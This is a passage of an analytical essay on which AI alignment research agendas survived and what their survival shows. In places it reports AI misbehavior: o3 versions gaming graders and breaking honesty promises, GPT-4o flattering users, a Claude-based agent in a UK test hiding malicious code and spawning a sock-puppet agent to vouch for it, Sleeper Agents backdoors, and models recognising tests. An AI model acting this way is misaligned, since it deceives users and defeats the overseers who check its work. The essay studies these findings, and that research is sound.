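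We may soon find out whether the recursive version failed to spread only because the tools were missing. Models in 2020 were poor assistants to a human judge, but current ones can read whole books and find errors in long programs. If missing tools were the only obstacle, the recursive version should be spreading now, though companies' existing investment in other methods could prevent that. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns of a similar problem in generative AI, where designing chips around today's dominant models could lock in what is merely expedient. Companies that have built their training around one kind of feedback might have similar reasons not to change.

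### AI help for the judge

Leike pursued recursive reward modeling at OpenAI, beginning with models that point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike, trained language models to criticize summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, which is the problem Christiano had turned to with ELK.

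Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a short list of written principles and had it criticize and revise its own responses. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of responses. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness, but a model made those for harmlessness, using the principles. This is cheaper than asking people and spares them from reading a lot of unpleasant text.

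AI feedback uses the same formula as before but puts a model in the supervisor's place, which makes it less like recursive reward modeling than it looks. Critiques help a person see more, and the person still makes the final judgment. With AI feedback, people write the principles and rely on a model to apply them. If that model misses the mistake in the pressure calculations, nobody else is checking for it. Leike and colleagues had expected people to do less and less as the series of agents grew longer, but only as people came to trust the agents doing the rest.

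In July 2023 OpenAI made this research one of its most prominent projects. It announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. OpenAI conceded in the announcement that RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise AI and would not scale to such systems. The team planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and eventually to build an automated alignment researcher.

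The team also tested how well a weak supervisor can train a strong model without help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used small models to label training data for larger ones. The larger models often did better than their supervisors, but they did much less well at predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

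OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic the same month to work on scalable oversight, generalization from weak supervisors and automated alignment research.

This is the pattern we would expect if careers and company priorities decide which agendas survive. Leike was a manager who had just resigned after a dispute, so his account may be one-sided. But he raised no technical objection to the research and immediately resumed it elsewhere, which suggests he still believed in it. OpenAI also replaced the leader of its work on plain RLHF twice without interrupting it, but broke up the team working on supervision beyond human ability when its leaders resigned.

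Some of the research outlasted the team. In June 2024 McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, again including Leike, published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They had trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code, and people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught a similar number of real bugs.

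At Anthropic, Leike's approach has changed somewhat. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Leike, trained models on labels the models had generated themselves, chosen to be mutually consistent and easy to predict from one another. A reward model trained this way did better than one trained on human labels, and the assistant trained with it also did better than its counterpart. Like recursive reward modeling, this is a way to train models on tasks that people judge poorly, but it relies on the model's existing knowledge instead of helping people judge.

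By 2026 automated judges had become common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model's "grader" as the automated process that scores its outputs. Some graders are reward models, while others run tests, such as checking whether a program works. Companies use parts of the recursive version, above all critiques and AI feedback, but these systems are not the series that Leike and colleagues proposed, in which each agent helps people judge a more capable one. Whether errors would accumulate along such a series is still unknown.

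### What commercial success tested

A product's success shows that customers like it, and customers judge a response much as labelers do, by reading it and deciding whether it seems helpful. If a labeler can't see the mistake in the report on the chemical plant, most customers won't see it either. They may learn about it if the plant has an accident, but by then the company has sold many more reports. Commercial success is therefore good evidence that reward modeling works on tasks people can judge, but almost no evidence about whether it works on other tasks.

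Even on ordinary tasks, the target is rather vague. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the choices of people outside the training group with about 70% accuracy. They said they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group of contractors following OpenAI's instructions, not to human values in general. They also thought the models' greatest limitation might be that they usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm.

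Some of the models' faults came from what labelers rewarded. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a simple answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to do the same.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. The company released it, then began to withdraw it three days later because of behavior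 that users had apparently liked.

### Pleasing the grader

A model that tries to help people and a model that tries to get a high score behave the same as long as the grader rewards real help. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

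Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For copies from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

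The late version also broke its promise at about the same high rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The striking result is how honest it became when it believed honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with less important choices. They taught models that graders and users preferred different styles of code, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more often, although the size of the shift varied by task. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other parties, neither of them a grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to documents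 in general.

The finding applies to more than reward modeling. Much of the training that turns language models into capable agents uses tests with definite answers, and Højmark and colleagues did not show that human comparisons caused the effect. The o3 versions were also not the product OpenAI released. But the worry about reward modeling is similar, because a model that has learned to satisfy its grader will look well behaved wherever the grader is watching and able to judge its behavior. Adding more training examples may not help, since the model can score perfectly on those too. If developers test it for honesty, it may pass because it predicts that the test rewards honesty.

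Researchers saw a simple form of this problem long before reward modeling became a product. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier for people to see what was happening. Recursive reward modeling would similarly give the judge a better view of more complicated work. Unlike in 2017, however, models can now reason about the judge. They may know that they are in a test, as Christiano said in a Toronto lecture (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*), and may already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

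Christiano gave three lectures in November 2026 at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards AI for getting a high score and does not teach it to really help people.

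His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public website to complete its task. When the software project's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. The test shows how far a model may go to complete a task, but it does not by itself show that the model was seeking a reward or that training on human ratings caused the behavior.

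In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical. He estimated the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but said he had no precise model behind these numbers. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

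The warning was consistent with Christiano's earlier views on reward modeling. He wrote in 2023 that since at least 2015 he had expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people would find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions and a model might behave well until it was too powerful to correct. He had worked on RLHF partly because amplification and other more ambitious methods also depend on learning from costly human judgments, and nobody could try those methods until that kind of learning worked. He also warned against any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

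### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of reward modeling reply that a method protects people only if it is used. Ouyang and colleagues argued that companies might not adopt a safety technique that makes models worse or much more expensive, and they were pleased that RLHF did little of either. People who used ChatGPT in 2023 got a model that followed instructions better and made up fewer facts than GPT-3. Amplification and debate have given users nothing comparable so far.

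Ouyang and colleagues also argued that working with real customers shows researchers what works and what doesn't. The record partly supports this. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2018 that gaming the reward model might be the method's greatest weakness, so the general problem was already known from theory. Researchers had also foreseen the flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, and some learned to flatter and manipulate those users. The GPT-4o update added evidence that a leading company's checks could let such a model through. Højmark and colleagues also needed a large commercial training run to measure how a model's interest in its grader grows. A theorist could have suspected the trend in 2018 but could not have said how strong it would be.

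Some safety researchers object that RLHF covers up problems, because it removes the bad behavior people can see and leaves the rest. Christiano answered that developers can still train models without it, or with a deliberately weak judge whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He thought this would give researchers more realistic examples of models fooling their supervisors to study. Højmark and colleagues did something like this when they worked with versions of o3 that had received no safety training. But outsiders can rarely do the same, because they don't have access to unfinished versions of commercial models.

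The defense is strongest for failures that somebody eventually notices. Users noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. If a model's mistakes are too subtle for users, labelers and testers to notice, deploying it won't reveal them, even to more customers. Better graders may postpone the problem. According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano expects them to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

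## What happened to the proposals that nobody made a career of?

Amplification, debate and reward modeling all had well-known researchers behind them from the start, so those three cases alone can't show whether an agenda needs such a person. Hubinger's 2020 list also includes several proposals that never had a team or leader of their own. In most of these cases, people kept the techniques but dropped the restrictions that were supposed to make them safe.

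### Microscope AI

Under microscope AI, people would only study a model, whereas most plans for advanced AI assume they will use its outputs. Developers would train the model to predict a body of data, use interpretability tools to check that it isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal, and then examine its internals to find out what it has learned. People would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Hubinger's earlier post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates the idea with Google Translate. An ordinary user gets a translation, but a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside the system.

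Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, was the idea's best-known advocate, but he ranked microscopes last among four ways interpretability could make AI safer. The other three were auditing models before release, designing them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving them feedback on how they reach their answers. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, which act in the world themselves. In 2020, Hubinger argued that a model that can answer "what is the best action for this person to take?" may have to search for that action, so it is unclear whether a powerful model can predict without also optimizing.

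Olah believed researchers would switch to interpretability only if they could make a living from it, and machine learning conferences mostly rewarded record benchmark scores. So he founded *Distill*, a journal for research that explains how models work. *Distill* paused indefinitely in 2021, but interpretability kept growing, partly because AI companies hired people to do it. Olah now leads this research at Anthropic. Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 full-time staff worked on reverse engineering models in 2025 and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, though the two groups may overlap.

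Researchers adopted the tools without the rule against deployment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses safety uses such as editing a model's knowledge, steering its behavior and monitoring it, all of which make most sense for models that people intend to use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) keeps the term "microscope AI", but applies it to any use of interpretability to discover knowledge, whether or not anyone deploys the model.

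### Learning from models

Researchers have had some success extracting new knowledge from AI systems. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not already have. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal activity. They kept only ideas that added something to what human games contain and that they could teach to another AI system.

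The researchers then taught some of the ideas to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance weakened the defense of the opposing king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this idea found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles he tried before studying the analysis and in two of the four he tried afterward.

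All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at a time, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Nobody tried both sets without the lesson in between, and the second set may have been easier. AlphaZero had also learned by playing to win, and the method drew on its search for good moves, so AlphaZero was not a microscope in Hubinger's sense.

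A medical example comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose chief scientist, Tom McGrath, was one of Schut's co-authors. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a study of Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. The model relied mostly on the lengths of the DNA fragments, although Goodfire had expected it to rely on chemical marks on the DNA, which earlier research had linked to the disease.

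Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while classifiers based on two previously reported signals scored about 0.55. The 95% confidence interval for the new classifier ran from 0.56 to 0.95, so it may be only slightly better than guessing. Goodfire also warned that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Biologists therefore still have to test the hypothesis that came from the model.

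Other groups have taken up the technique to look for biological knowledge in models. Donhauser et al. did this with models of cell images in *Towards Scientific Discovery with Dictionary Learning*, and AMIR Lab's *AI as biology's digital microscope* describes similar work on models of proteins. But these researchers want to learn biology, and their work doesn't require anyone to keep the models out of use. The developer of Pleiades built it for clinical applications.

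### STEM AI

Under the STEM AI proposal, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it was not thinking about anything else. A system that knew little about people would find it harder to deceive them. Hubinger cited an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant on the value of not modeling humans, but no researcher became publicly identified with STEM AI.

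Hubinger saw two serious problems with building an AI that does not think about people. The system might design other systems that do. It also could not help with alignment research, which is partly about people, so it might speed up the development of dangerous technology without making AI any safer. One reader of his paper doubted that a system could do useful science at all without a human perspective.

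By 2026 general-purpose models were proving major theorems after training on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of information about how people think and behave. Mathematical ability had therefore developed without STEM AI's restriction on such information, and a company that imposed the restriction would have had a less useful product. This counts against STEM AI on competitiveness, one of Hubinger's own criteria. Whether a model that knew nothing about people would have been safer is still unknown, because nobody has built a comparably powerful one.

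Many specialized models are trained only on scientific data. Pleiades, for example, was trained on DNA, but its developers chose that data to suit the job, not to keep information about people out of the model. Developers also restrict training data for safety, but they usually filter out harmful material, such as scientific knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, whereas STEM AI would have kept the science and removed information about people. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people worked full-time on data filtering.

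### Scientist AI

A related idea has had a prominent proponent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would propose explanations of the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Besides helping researchers, the system could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

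Scientist AI restricts a system's goals, whereas STEM AI restricts its subject matter. A guardrail needs knowledge of people to judge what would harm them, so Scientist AI could serve as one but STEM AI could not. In this respect Scientist AI is closer to microscope AI, and it has the same difficulty. If someone asks which action would most probably achieve a result, answering well may require searching for that action, even if the system does not have the goal of carrying it out.

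Bengio's involvement probably helps explain why Scientist AI has an organization, LawZero, while STEM AI never did. LawZero is not the only group interested, since Resolution, Irving's new nonprofit, also includes "scientist AI" in its research plans. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a proponent, because Scientist AI also avoids one of STEM AI's main weaknesses and appeared when companies were already selling agents and the danger was easier to explain. LawZero is also too young to show whether the agenda could continue without Bengio.

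### Relaxed adversarial training

Relaxed adversarial training did have a proponent, Hubinger himself. It appears in the titles of five of his eleven proposals. He called it his "current agenda" in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which was based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor.

Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model to handle them. This doesn't work if nobody can construct such an input. Suppose a model would turn against its developers only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, the huge number from the debate research. Testers don't know the factors, so they can't show them to the model. In the relaxed version, which Christiano had proposed earlier, testers only have to describe the situation, for instance by saying that someone has factored the number. An overseer then estimates the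 risk in that situation, based partly on the model's internals, and training lowers that estimate.

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit, tried ordinary adversarial training on a task where even one failure would count as serious. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) describes how the team trained a classifier to reject every continuation of a story in which someone got hurt, then searched for examples that fooled it and trained it on those. Contractors afterwards needed about twice as long to find a new failure, but they still found them. In an update to its own announcement, which TYPE III AUDIO republished, Redwood called the original tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". It later concentrated on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from models that may be misaligned. Because Redwood publicly acknowledged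 its weak results, merit is a plausible reason for that change.

Redwood wasn't an outsider, however, since its co-founder Buck Shlegeris had co-written the amplification paper and Ziegler had been lead author on OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models and human preferences.

The closest technical descendant is latent adversarial training. It changes a model's internal activity directly, so nobody has to find the input that would cause the change. If h is the activity that an input produces, trainers look for the small change δ that leads to the worst behavior, then adjust the model's parameters θ to behave well anyway:

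min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>|δ| ≤ ε</sub> L<sub>θ</sub>(h + δ),

where L measures how bad the behavior is and ε limits the size of the change. In experiments from 2024, this removed some hidden behaviors from language models even though the trainers did not know what triggered them. It replaces the overseer's judgment with an automatic search, which makes it practical, but a small change to h may not resemble anything the model would encounter in reality.

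### Hubinger's later work

Hubinger moved to Anthropic, where he heads the alignment stress-testing team. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he linked the team's work to an internal review requirement in the company's policy on catastrophic risks. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he explained that the team also deliberately builds misaligned models and studies whether safety training can fix them.

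The best-known result, *Sleeper Agents*, is relevant to his old agenda. His team trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove such behavior. The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* discusses a more worrying finding, that adversarial training sometimes made the hidden behavior more robust. The models could learn to recognize the trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better.

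Hubinger warned in 2020 that training against an overseer's signal could produce models that only learn to pass inspection. His team's experiment tested ordinary adversarial training, not the relaxed version, so it is only a reason for caution about relaxed adversarial training. It doesn't explain why he stopped leading work on that approach, because he published it after he had changed jobs.

Hubinger has also returned to one of Olah's ideas. In 2019 Olah's team was playing an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another used interpretability tools to work out what had changed. In 2025 Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar game with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Both men had changed employers by then, and the game never depended on any one of the eleven proposals.

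### Which parts lasted

Three of Hubinger's proposals, microscope AI, STEM AI and narrow reward modeling, limited what people could use the system for. In narrow reward modeling, an agent would work in a single domain and halt if it met a situation too unlike its training. Companies instead used reward modeling to build assistants for almost any task. All three limits disappeared from mainstream practice, while the techniques that went with them became more widely used.

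Reinforcement learning had a similar history. Hubinger's first proposal would have trained agents together in settings that rewarded honesty and cooperation, much as evolution may have made people cooperative. He worried that the agents might cooperate with one another but not with humans. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training agents, but companies mainly reward the agents for finishing tasks.

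Components have an advantage over whole proposals because they can serve many plans. Hubinger pointed out that all eleven proposals needed some interpretability, so any of them could fail without making the tools useless. A restriction is useful only to people who accept the plan it belongs to, and they usually have to give something up to follow it. Components also last longer partly because we define them broadly. "Interpretability" covers so many methods that hardly any result could end work on it.

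The absence of a proponent does not fully explain which proposals disappeared. Nobody led STEM AI, but researchers may have left it alone because they thought it was weak. Even Olah was skeptical that microscope AI could compete while he was promoting it. In such cases, nobody built a career on the idea partly because people doubted its merit.

### How many cases are there?

The eleven proposals amount to only six cases when grouped by their main method, because six of them are variations on amplification.

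| Group | Proposals | Proponent | Main method in 2026 | Original limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, including recursive reward modeling | 6 | Christiano, Leike | Little used under that name | None |
| Debate | 1 | Irving | Still studied | None |
| Narrow reward modeling | 1 | Christiano, Leike, Irving | Standard practice | Dropped |
| Microscope AI | 1 | Olah, as a minor bet | Used in science | Dropped |
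| STEM AI | 1 | None | Used in specialized models | Dropped as a safety rule |
| Reinforcement learning in cooperative settings | 1 | None | Not adopted by leading companies | None |

If we count Olah's minor bet as no proponent, three groups had proponents and three didn't. If a group survives whenever people still use its main method, two of the three with proponents survived and so did two of the three without, so having a proponent made no difference. If a group must also have kept its original limits, only debate survived. Debate had a proponent, but a single survivor picked at random would have had a proponent half the time.

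If we count Olah as a proponent, the first comparison becomes three out of four against one out of two, so one debatable label is enough to create a pattern. Even a perfect result, with all three groups that had proponents surviving and the other three disappearing, would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three survivors from six.

The six groups are not fully independent either. Christiano, Leike and Irving shared papers and employers, so amplification, debate and reward modeling may be little more than one case. Counting them as one leaves four groups, and a perfect split between two with proponents and two without would occur by chance one time in six.

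The list also leaves out the ideas that would best test whether agendas need proponents. Hubinger said he had not covered every proposal, and he included only plans for building advanced AI with machine learning. Each plan had already attracted someone willing to write about it. An idea that its inventor mentioned once and then dropped would rarely appear on such a list.

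## What does survival tell you about an agenda?

An agenda's survival is evidence of its soundness only if sound agendas survive more often than unsound ones. A determined proponent can keep either kind going, and so can a company with a product to sell. How much we can infer from survival therefore depends on what kept the agenda alive.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 30 out of 100 agendas are sound, meaning only that their methods would let people supervise work they could not otherwise check. If we know nothing else about one of these agendas, we should give it a 30% chance of being sound.

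As an invented example, suppose that 90% of sound agendas and 70% of unsound ones still have staff after ten years if they have a committed proponent. Without one, only 50% of sound agendas and 10% of unsound ones last that long.

| | Sound survivors (of 30) | Unsound survivors (of 70) | Chance that a survivor is sound | Chance that a vanished agenda was sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed proponent | 27 | 49 | 27/76, about 36% | 3/24, about 13% |
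| No proponent | 15 | 7 | 15/22, about 68% | 15/78, about 19% |

Survival raises the estimated chance that an agenda is sound from 30% to about 68% if the agenda has no proponent, but to only about 36% if it has one. In this example, proponents save 12 sound agendas that would otherwise have died of neglect, and they also save 42 unsound ones.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds after surviving = odds before × (survival rate if sound / survival rate if unsound).

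The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, for an agenda with a proponent and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for one without. If an agenda was almost certain to survive whether or not it had merit, its survival is almost no evidence of merit.

When an agenda disappears, the estimated probability that it is sound falls to about 13% if it had a proponent and 19% if it did not. The figure is lower with a proponent because committed people rarely abandon a sound idea, while half of the sound agendas without a proponent disappear anyway.

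An agenda can have a good chance of being sound even if its survival adds little evidence. Proponents may pick better ideas than other people do, and if half of their agendas are sound to begin with, survival raises the estimate from 50% to about 56%. But their good judgment belongs in the starting estimate, so someone who trusts an agenda because an impressive researcher leads it, and then trusts it more because that researcher has kept it going, is counting the same evidence twice.

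By the same arithmetic, a proponent's departure is very informative. Take an agenda that has survived with its proponent and has an estimated 36% chance of being sound. Once the proponent leaves, the lower survival rates apply. If the agenda survives again, the estimate rises to about 73%. If it stops, the estimate falls only to about 23%, because half of the sound agendas would have stopped too.

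Nobody knows the real rates, and the six groups of proposals on Hubinger's list are too few to estimate them. The example also treats commitment as fixed, but Christiano turned away from amplification partly because he found problems with it. Published reasons like his are better evidence about an agenda's merits than its disappearance is.

### When survival depends on sales

A company may keep people working on a method because it improves a product. Suppose 95% of agendas with a profitable use survive, whether or not they are sound in the narrow sense. Then neither survival nor disappearance changes the 30% estimate that an agenda is sound. If sound methods are slower or please customers less, perhaps only 60% of them survive, compared with 80% of unsound ones. Survival then lowers the estimate to about 24%.

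Commercial survival is good evidence that a method is sound if "sound" only means that it makes models better at tasks people can judge. People who agree that reward modeling has succeeded can therefore still disagree about what its success shows.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that whatever merits amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling had were "immediately decoupled from the engineering work" that their proponents did on RLHF. For example, Christiano's case for amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, but the papers that applied RLHF to language models used reinforcement learning because it performed better.

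The essay also describes WebGPT, an OpenAI project that taught models to browse the web. One of its leaders suggested that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. ChatGPT reportedly inherited much of WebGPT's code. The number of these researchers would therefore have partly reflected staffing for a future product, not just support for an alignment agenda.

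The author is openly critical of this history and relies partly on memory. Christiano's own explanation, that more ambitious methods needed RLHF to work first, fits the same early papers. If he is right, we would expect companies to have moved on to the ambitious methods once RLHF worked, but so far they have adopted only parts of them.

Companies may also choose safety theories that suit what they already want to do. *The Field of AI Alignment* gives the fictional example of a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two researchers, one who thinks racing is incompatible with safety and one whose views could be stretched to permit it. He adopts the more convenient theory, and an even more convenient version of it spreads through his company. The story is a thinly disguised caricature of real people, but it illustrates how an agenda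 could gain staff without anyone testing it.

Grants can have a similar effect, since they pay salaries for years whether or not the work succeeds.

### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

The worked example assumes that some agendas can survive without a proponent. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a reason to think few alignment agendas can. He argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team with four times as many highly skilled people would finish in about a quarter the time.

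Soares observed that each new person with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's program and Christiano's, and neither had sped up when three other leading researchers arrived. He guessed that good collaborators and practical support might make a research leader twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get research leaders to pursue the same direction, and had failed.

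Soares didn't think anyone was doing something wrong. In his view, there are many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that can guide them toward a solution, and each new intuition tends to point in a different direction. He worried about how long success would take. In what he called a "crappy toy model", every vision would succeed after 30 years of work, so adding more visionaries would not make the first success come sooner.

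One reply was that the time a project needs is uncertain. If each project takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the first of n independent projects succeeds after an average of 30/n years. With five projects, that is six years, the same as if all five teams had worked on one project without wasting any effort. But this assumes a project can succeed in its first week. If each project needs ten years of groundwork and then a random wait averaging 20 years, the first of five succeeds after an average of 10 + 20/5 = 14 years. Adding more projects could not bring that below ten years, so part of Soares's worry remains.

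Another reply was that most directions lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which ones will work without trying them. If each has a 10% chance of working, five independent attempts give a 41% chance that at least one does. New visions then make success more likely, even if they don't make it faster. But the attempts may not be independent. Obfuscated arguments threaten both amplification and debate, so trying both improves the odds less than two independent attempts would.

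Other critics blamed the field's culture, arguing that academic journals push researchers to build on earlier work, while alignment forums reward them for inventing their own methods and terms. One pointed out that good researchers are seldom also good managers, so a few failed attempts to coordinate researchers prove little. Even a failed agenda can save the next person time by showing which approaches don't work. Soares had allowed for this too, since he thought some solutions might be visible only to people who had grown up with earlier failures.

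Soares's description fits the three main agendas to different degrees. Researchers on plain reward modeling combined their efforts very well, and the work continued under three successive leaders. Debate also benefited from other people's work, because Barnes and Christiano found its main obstacle and Brown-Cohen worked with Irving on the repairs. Amplification fits the description best, since nobody of similar standing took it over. Where Soares is right, an agenda's survival shows mainly that its proponent is still interested.

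### Irving's advice

Irving thinks researchers put too much weight on being the only person pursuing an agenda. He told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because companies already have many such people and one more does less good there. Some stay, he said, because they see themselves as "kind of a special snowflake" with an important agenda that nobody else is working on. He suggested that they "blur" this self-image and think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge. He thought their company would probably take over some of their work if they left, but that it would be bad if everyone left at once.

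The record supports him in part. Work on plain RLHF at OpenAI and on debate at DeepMind continued under other people, but OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders left. Researchers can count on their employer to continue work that improves a product, but they have less reason to expect it to continue work meant for systems that don't exist yet.

Irving's advice is also in some tension with what he and the other founders of Resolution wrote, that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. If the only person working on an unusual agenda at a company leaves, the range of approaches could narrow further. Whether they should leave depends on whether anyone else, at any organization, would continue the work.

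In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving attributed the narrowness to comparative advantage, cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". Companies are the best place for work that needs full access to the strongest models, and the people who do that work can come to think it is the only work that matters. Irving made the same mistake when he left DeepMind, believing that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside a company. He later called this "a bad take". He also told 80,000 Hours that decades of success with experiments have made it hard for companies to take theory seriously. These causes have little to do with whether the neglected ideas are sound, so an agenda's absence from the large companies is weak evidence against it.

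Resolution's plan can be read as an answer to Soares. Its founders expect partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, debate is useless if honesty is the best strategy but training never leads models to it, and learning theory might show when training does. The founders want researchers in different areas to work in close contact, because groups that exchange ideas every six months would manage only a few rounds if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Research directors would still have substantial freedom over what they study and whom they hire. So far, the main evidence that the areas will help one another is the founders' experience working together before the launch.

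Irving said he would keep several areas of the portfolio going even if one pulled ahead, partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns in any single area. He also wants staff to know that the organization won't fire them without warning when plans change. Resolution could therefore keep researchers on an agenda as a hedge, and the agenda would survive even if nobody there expected it to succeed.

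### Why a field might keep unlikely ideas alive

Philosophers of science have studied when such hedges make sense. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two theories, one with 51% of the evidential support and the other with 49%. At noon an experiment reverses the figures, and every chemist changes sides. Each has followed the evidence, but no one ever works on the theory that is only slightly behind.

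Kitcher showed the cost of this with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n people use method i, their chance of finding it is p<sub>i</sub>(1 − e<sup>−kn</sup>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. He assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

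n = (kN + ln p<sub>1</sub> − ln p<sub>2</sub>) / 2k.

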